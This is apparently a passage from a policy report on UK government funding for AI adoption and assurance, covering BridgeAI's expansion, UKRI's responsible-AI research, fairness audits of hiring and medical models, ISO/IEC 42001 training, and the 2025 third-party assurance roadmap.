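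The two official descriptions of the £100 million differ somewhat. The press release says it covers matching British companies with British AI, along with support on skills, AI assurance and practical help. The interim response to the AI Champions, the industry figures whom ministers had asked to write adoption plans for their sectors, describes a grant fund. AI companies and their customers would apply together to test advanced tools "in live operational environments". Such tests could fix a weakness of the first phase, because a tool that has worked in a customer's daily business is much closer to adoption than a prototype. Neither document states over what period the money will be spent or whether it comes out of UKRI's existing budget.

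The 2021 Strategy promised help for sectors where AI use was low, and the choice of sectors moves BridgeAI away from that commitment. Only one of the four sectors Innovate UK chose, the creative industries, is among the eight in the Industrial Strategy. According to the government's own evidence, firms in those eight use AI more than average. techUK's figures show that 51% of creative businesses and 39% of digital and technology firms already use it.

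There is a reasonable case for the change. The five sectors that the OECD expects to gain the most productivity from AI are among the eight, and British AI companies may find customers there more quickly. But the change leaves less support for farms and haulage firms. *Boosting productivity*, from the employers' organisation the CBI, welcomed the expansion but called it limited in scope, because many firms outside the eight sectors lack support in adopting any kind of technology. Innovate UK has not said clearly whether the original sectors will keep their support. Its programme page, *BridgeAI*, still listed them after the third annual report came out.

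By early December 2026, six months after the announcement, Innovate UK did not appear to have opened a competition for the new money. This money is easy to confuse with a different £100 million that the government announced at the end of August in HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). That competition is for AI in the public sector and is not part of BridgeAI.

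The Budget of 28 October 2026 made the outlook less certain. The government had already decided to cut departments' capital budgets, which include research and innovation, by 1% to help pay for defence. Coe (2026) reported in *The Budget* that the chancellor, John Healey, cut them by another 1% for the three years from 2027-28. Coe put BIST's likely loss at around £1 billion over four years, and most of BIST's capital goes to UKRI. The government had described the June package as ringfenced, which may protect BridgeAI, but ministers have yet to decide where the cuts will fall.

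UKRI must also concentrate £1 billion on "big bets" in priority clusters around the country, in line with the Industrial Strategy. Coe expects it to do this partly by relabelling and adjusting what Innovate UK already spends. BridgeAI's new sectors would suit that plan, but its grants have so far gone to firms wherever they are, and Innovate UK may now have to favour those in a cluster. Coe doubts that the details of the cuts will be known before the 2027 spending review.

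## Trustworthy AI and assurance

In June 2026 the government added AI assurance to the support that BridgeAI was to offer. The 2021 Strategy had assigned assurance to other bodies. The government asked the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) to publish a roadmap for assurance, and the Office for AI to write the white paper on regulation. It also planned an AI Standards Hub to coordinate British work on international technical standards, but did not say who would run it. By the time of the 2022 Action Plan, the government had announced that The Alan Turing Institute would lead the pilot, with support from BSI and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national measurement institute.

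UKRI's numbered commitment was to support work on the trustworthiness, acceptability, adoptability and transparency of AI through the National AI R&I Programme. Ministers did not define these four qualities or explain how to measure them. The four do not always go together, since a system can be easy to adopt and popular with its users without deserving their trust.

Ministers also expected the Programme's work on AI theory to support safety. There is no sign of a programme under that name, so it is hard to link any research to this promise. EPSRC's call for hubs on the mathematical foundations of AI is the nearest match from the early years. In 2026 UKRI launched two laboratories for fundamental AI research, each with around £8 million initially and more to follow after an assessment in the autumn. One of them, BOLD, is looking for new ways to build AI, and its aims include efficiency, openness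 and a closer fit with what people need. This work could help with safety, but UKRI presents it mainly as a way to secure British capability.

The government now has a separate body for safety research, the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models. The institute is to get an extra £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

### What an auditor tests

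The idea of assurance comes from accountancy, where an outsider checks a company's books so that investors don't have to rely on the managers' word. An AI auditor does much the same for claims about an AI system.

To test a seller's claim that its software ranks job applicants fairly, an auditor can give the software a set of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. The UK government's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) reports that Coefficient Systems, a software company, and Bays Consulting did this with nine large language models. For each of four jobs, they generated eight nearly identical CVs, gave them names that suggested different ethnic groups and sexes, and had each model rank them 200 times. One model favoured black candidates for a job in human resources and Asian candidates for a job in software engineering. It also tended to prefer women for the human resources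 job and men for the engineering one.

The auditor then calculates a measure of bias from the rankings. Coefficient and Bays used the disparate impact ratio, which is the rate at which a system selects people from one group divided by the rate for another. For example, if half the CVs have women's names, and a woman comes top in 80 of the 200 rankings and a man in 120, the ratio is 80/120, or about 0.67. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but British equality law has no such threshold, so the auditor has to justify both the measure and the cut-off.

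Technical standards make these tests easier to repeat and compare. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), BSI's auditing service standardises its measurements using ISO/IEC 24027, an international document on bias in AI. The government describes certification against ISO/IEC 24027 only as a future possibility, so for now the employer would get a report of results rather than a certificate.

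That report shows the employer whether this version of the software treats the tested groups differently for the tested jobs, and by how much. It doesn't show whether the software finds the best candidates or how recruiters will use the rankings, and the result may not hold after the next update. Coefficient and Bays also found that many commercial CV-screening products are "black boxes", so an auditor may be able to measure a bias but not explain it.

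### UKRI's research on responsible AI

UKRI and Innovate UK later funded or ran five main schemes in this area. Only the two research programmes clearly fit what the Strategy had assigned to UKRI.

| Scheme | Public money | Who paid | Who did the work | Relation to the 2021 Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem | £8.5 million | Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) | Researchers, with the Ada Lovelace Institute | Fits UKRI's commitment |
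| Responsible AI UK | £31 million at first | UKRI | A consortium under the University of Southampton | Fits UKRI's commitment |
| Accelerating Trustworthy AI | Up to £21 million | Innovate UK | Businesses | Later addition, close to UKRI's commitment |
| Fairness Innovation Challenge | Over £465,000 | DSIT | Four project teams; Innovate UK ran the competition | Later addition |
| Standards training and advice | Not stated | BridgeAI | BSI | Later addition |

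The AHRC programme, which came first, uses the arts, humanities and social sciences to study the ethical questions AI raises, and one of its aims is to build public trust, according to Robotics and Innovation's *Major AI ethics programme launched in UK first*. Its size is in some doubt. Design Informatics' *New AHRC grant awarded to Ewa Luger*, which announced Luger and Shannon Vallor as its directors, put it at £3.5 million, not £8.5 million, though the smaller figure may cover only the first part of the work.

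In February 2024 the AHRC funded ten scoping studies to help define responsible AI in education, policing and the creative industries, according to UKRI's *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations*. Researchers were still working on that definition nearly two and a half years after ministers had promised new capabilities in trustworthy AI. The work was reasonable to fund, but it was a long way from producing a method that an auditor could use.

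The largest award, £31 million, went to the Southampton consortium in June 2023, according to the UK government's *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*. The amount matches the joint call on responsible AI from three research councils and Innovate UK. The consortium became Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), which now puts UKRI's investment at £35 million and has distributed more than £17 million to projects. RAi UK is probably the best match for UKRI's 2021 commitment because it brought several councils and Innovate UK together on one subject, as the Programme was meant to do.

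### Innovate UK's competitions

Innovate UK's own contribution was mainly a two-phase competition to speed up the adoption of trusted and responsible AI by "reducing bottlenecks" in development and deployment, according to the information for applicants in Innovate UK's *Accelerating trustworthy AI*. The first phase funded 42 feasibility studies with £2 million, or about £48,000 each. The second gave £19 million to 21 projects, an average of about £900,000, according to UKRI's *£19 million to accelerate trustworthy and responsible AI*. The government described the feasibility studies as part of BridgeAI, so adding the £21 million to that programme's £100 million could count some of the money twice.

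These grants funded two kinds of work. Some of the winners that BusinessCloud listed were making their own products more dependable. Algomo, for example, was working on false answers from customer service chatbots, and Robok on AI for safer and more efficient logistics. Others were building ways to check AI. RAIQC was developing tools to evaluate medical imaging AI before it goes on sale and to monitor it afterwards. Both kinds can make AI more trustworthy, but only the second adds to the country's supply of assurance. Innovate UK's annual report on BridgeAI gives one set of totals for all 11 of the programme's grant competitions, so it doesn't show this one's results.

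Innovate UK delivered the much smaller Fairness Innovation Challenge but did not fund it. CDEI, by then part of DSIT, launched the challenge in October 2023 with up to £400,000. The Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforce the laws on discrimination and data protection, were to help guide the winners, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023). The Open University was one of four winners out of 75 entries. It received £103,911, and Coefficient and Bays received £100,000, according to ACE (2024), a government unit through which the two companies had met.

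The challenge ended in March 2025, and the government published the findings that December. Besides the work on CVs, there were three projects:

- The Open University examined its own system for predicting which students need help. It found varying levels of gender and disability bias across modules. In focus groups, tutors generally trusted the system's alerts, but their training and judgement kept them from following the predictions uncritically.
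- The Alan Turing Institute tested FinBERT, a model that judges whether financial text is positive or negative. The model treated statements about richer and poorer parts of the world about equally, but its performance on real news was inconsistent. Adding a strongly positive statement or large numbers could change its verdict.
- King's College London studied a model that hospitals were piloting to predict cardiac arrest. On more than 10,000 patient records, it did worse for people with short medical histories, such as younger patients and emergency admissions. The team redesigned the model, and clinicians agreed with the new version in about 90% of test cases.

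The government concluded that all four projects had found some bias. This slightly overstates the FinBERT result, which was mainly that the model was easy to mislead. Still, for under half a million pounds, the challenge produced specific findings about named systems and free tools such as Fairground, which developers can use to test CV-screening software. But the findings do not amount to independent audits, because the Open University checked its own system, and Coefficient and Bays tested general language models rather than the hiring products that employers buy.

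### Standards training in BridgeAI

BSI's part in BridgeAI was to teach small firms how to manage AI. The main course covers ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. Ministers had mentioned the draft standard in the 2021 Strategy, saying it would help organisations that develop or use AI.

The standard covers who is responsible for an organisation's AI, how the organisation assesses risks and what it does when something goes wrong. A company can manage its AI well by this standard and still have a biased model, so an audit like the one above is a separate job.

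BSI trained 171 small and medium-sized firms in this and two related standards. Twenty of them also got three days each with a consultant, who compared their practices with the standards and drew up a plan to close the gaps. By the end of 2025, 37 organisations had gained BSI's qualification in AI management, according to Innovate UK. These numbers are small compared with the 5,000 organisations that BridgeAI supported. Training or a qualification for staff also doesn't mean that a firm meets the standard. For that it needs certification, and UKAS, the national accreditation service, is still developing a way to accredit the bodies that certify firms against ISO/IEC 42001.

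The Strategy had not required Innovate UK to do any of this. But ministers wanted firms in the adoption programme to develop and use AI responsibly, so BSI's training was a sensible way to fill in a vague part of the adoption commitment.

### The 2025 roadmap and its fund

By September 2025 the government had concluded that Britain had plenty of assurance firms but no good way to tell which ones were competent. None of the existing certifications in AI assurance came from an organisation with UKAS accreditation. The government also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

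In its roadmap for third-party assurance, DSIT considered three remedies: certifying individual auditors, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals because it judged the market too young for the other two. Certifying methods can also be slow and expensive, which would have favoured large firms, and it might have suggested a consensus on best practice that didn't yet exist.

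DSIT also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to test highly capable AI, and said a first round would open in spring 2026. In January 2026 it gave NPL a four-year contract worth £10.5 million before VAT to set up a Centre for AI Measurement. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) describes this as a direct award, made without a competition. NPL calls the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund and expects it to deliver the fund's objectives, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes it as part of the £11 million. If the whole contract comes out of the fund, only £0.5 million is left for other recipients. In July, the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) still listed the fund as active but did not mention an open round. Innovate UK, which runs grant competitions, has no stated role in the fund.

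The consortium DSIT had promised in the roadmap followed on 8 June 2026, the day of the BridgeAI expansion. BCS, the professional body for IT, chairs it, and techUK leads a group representing industry, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). In its first year, the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills auditors need, and work out what information they need from clients. Clients are often reluctant to hand over data or models, so agreement on this information could matter more than the code. BCS has an interest in the outcome. It said in *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* that the plans reflected its members' long-standing recommendations, and it would be an obvious candidate to run a future register of auditors.

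The government hopes that the UK's AI assurance market will grow from about £1 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion by 2035, which would take growth of about 30% a year. Past growth is a poor guide because counts of firms are inconsistent. In the BridgeAI annual report, the number of British AI assurance companies rises from 17 in 2023 to 84 in 2024, but the government's roadmap gives two other counts from about the same time, 161 and 524. The 84 are probably specialists, while the 524 seem to include larger companies that sell assurance alongside other services. The BridgeAI report doesn't clearly identify a study behind its figures, so much of the apparent rise could come from a wider search or a looser definition.

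### Can a promoter of AI pay for scrutiny?

One objection to giving Innovate UK work of this kind is that it has reason to prefer training courses and product improvements to tests that might embarrass the companies it funds. The agency counts organisations supported and projects funded, and an audit that stops a product from going on sale adds to neither. The record gives the objection some support. The stated aim of Innovate UK's largest scheme on trustworthy AI was faster adoption, and DSIT provided the money for the fairness projects.

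Ministers and Innovate UK would reply that scrutiny helps adoption because firms buy what they can trust. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made this argument when he announced NPL's centre, and Digital Catapult lists lack of trust among the barriers that keep pilots from becoming everyday tools. The argument is convincing when faults harm the buyer, as when a company's chatbot invents refund policies and the company is willing to pay for a test that catches the error.

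The incentive to check an AI tool is weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. A rejected job applicant doesn't choose the software and will probably never see the audit. The employer is liable for discrimination, which gives it some reason to check, but until someone sues, it may be satisfied with a biased tool that saves time. Public money for scrutiny is most useful in such cases, and there is a good argument for keeping it with a body like the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which has no adoption targets.

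The next phase of BridgeAI is supposed to test AI tools in customers' live operations. Innovate UK could do more by making its grants conditional on an independent check before a tool affects workers or the public. When the UK Government announced the £100 million, it promised support on assurance but gave no figure for it, and did not commit to requiring such checks.
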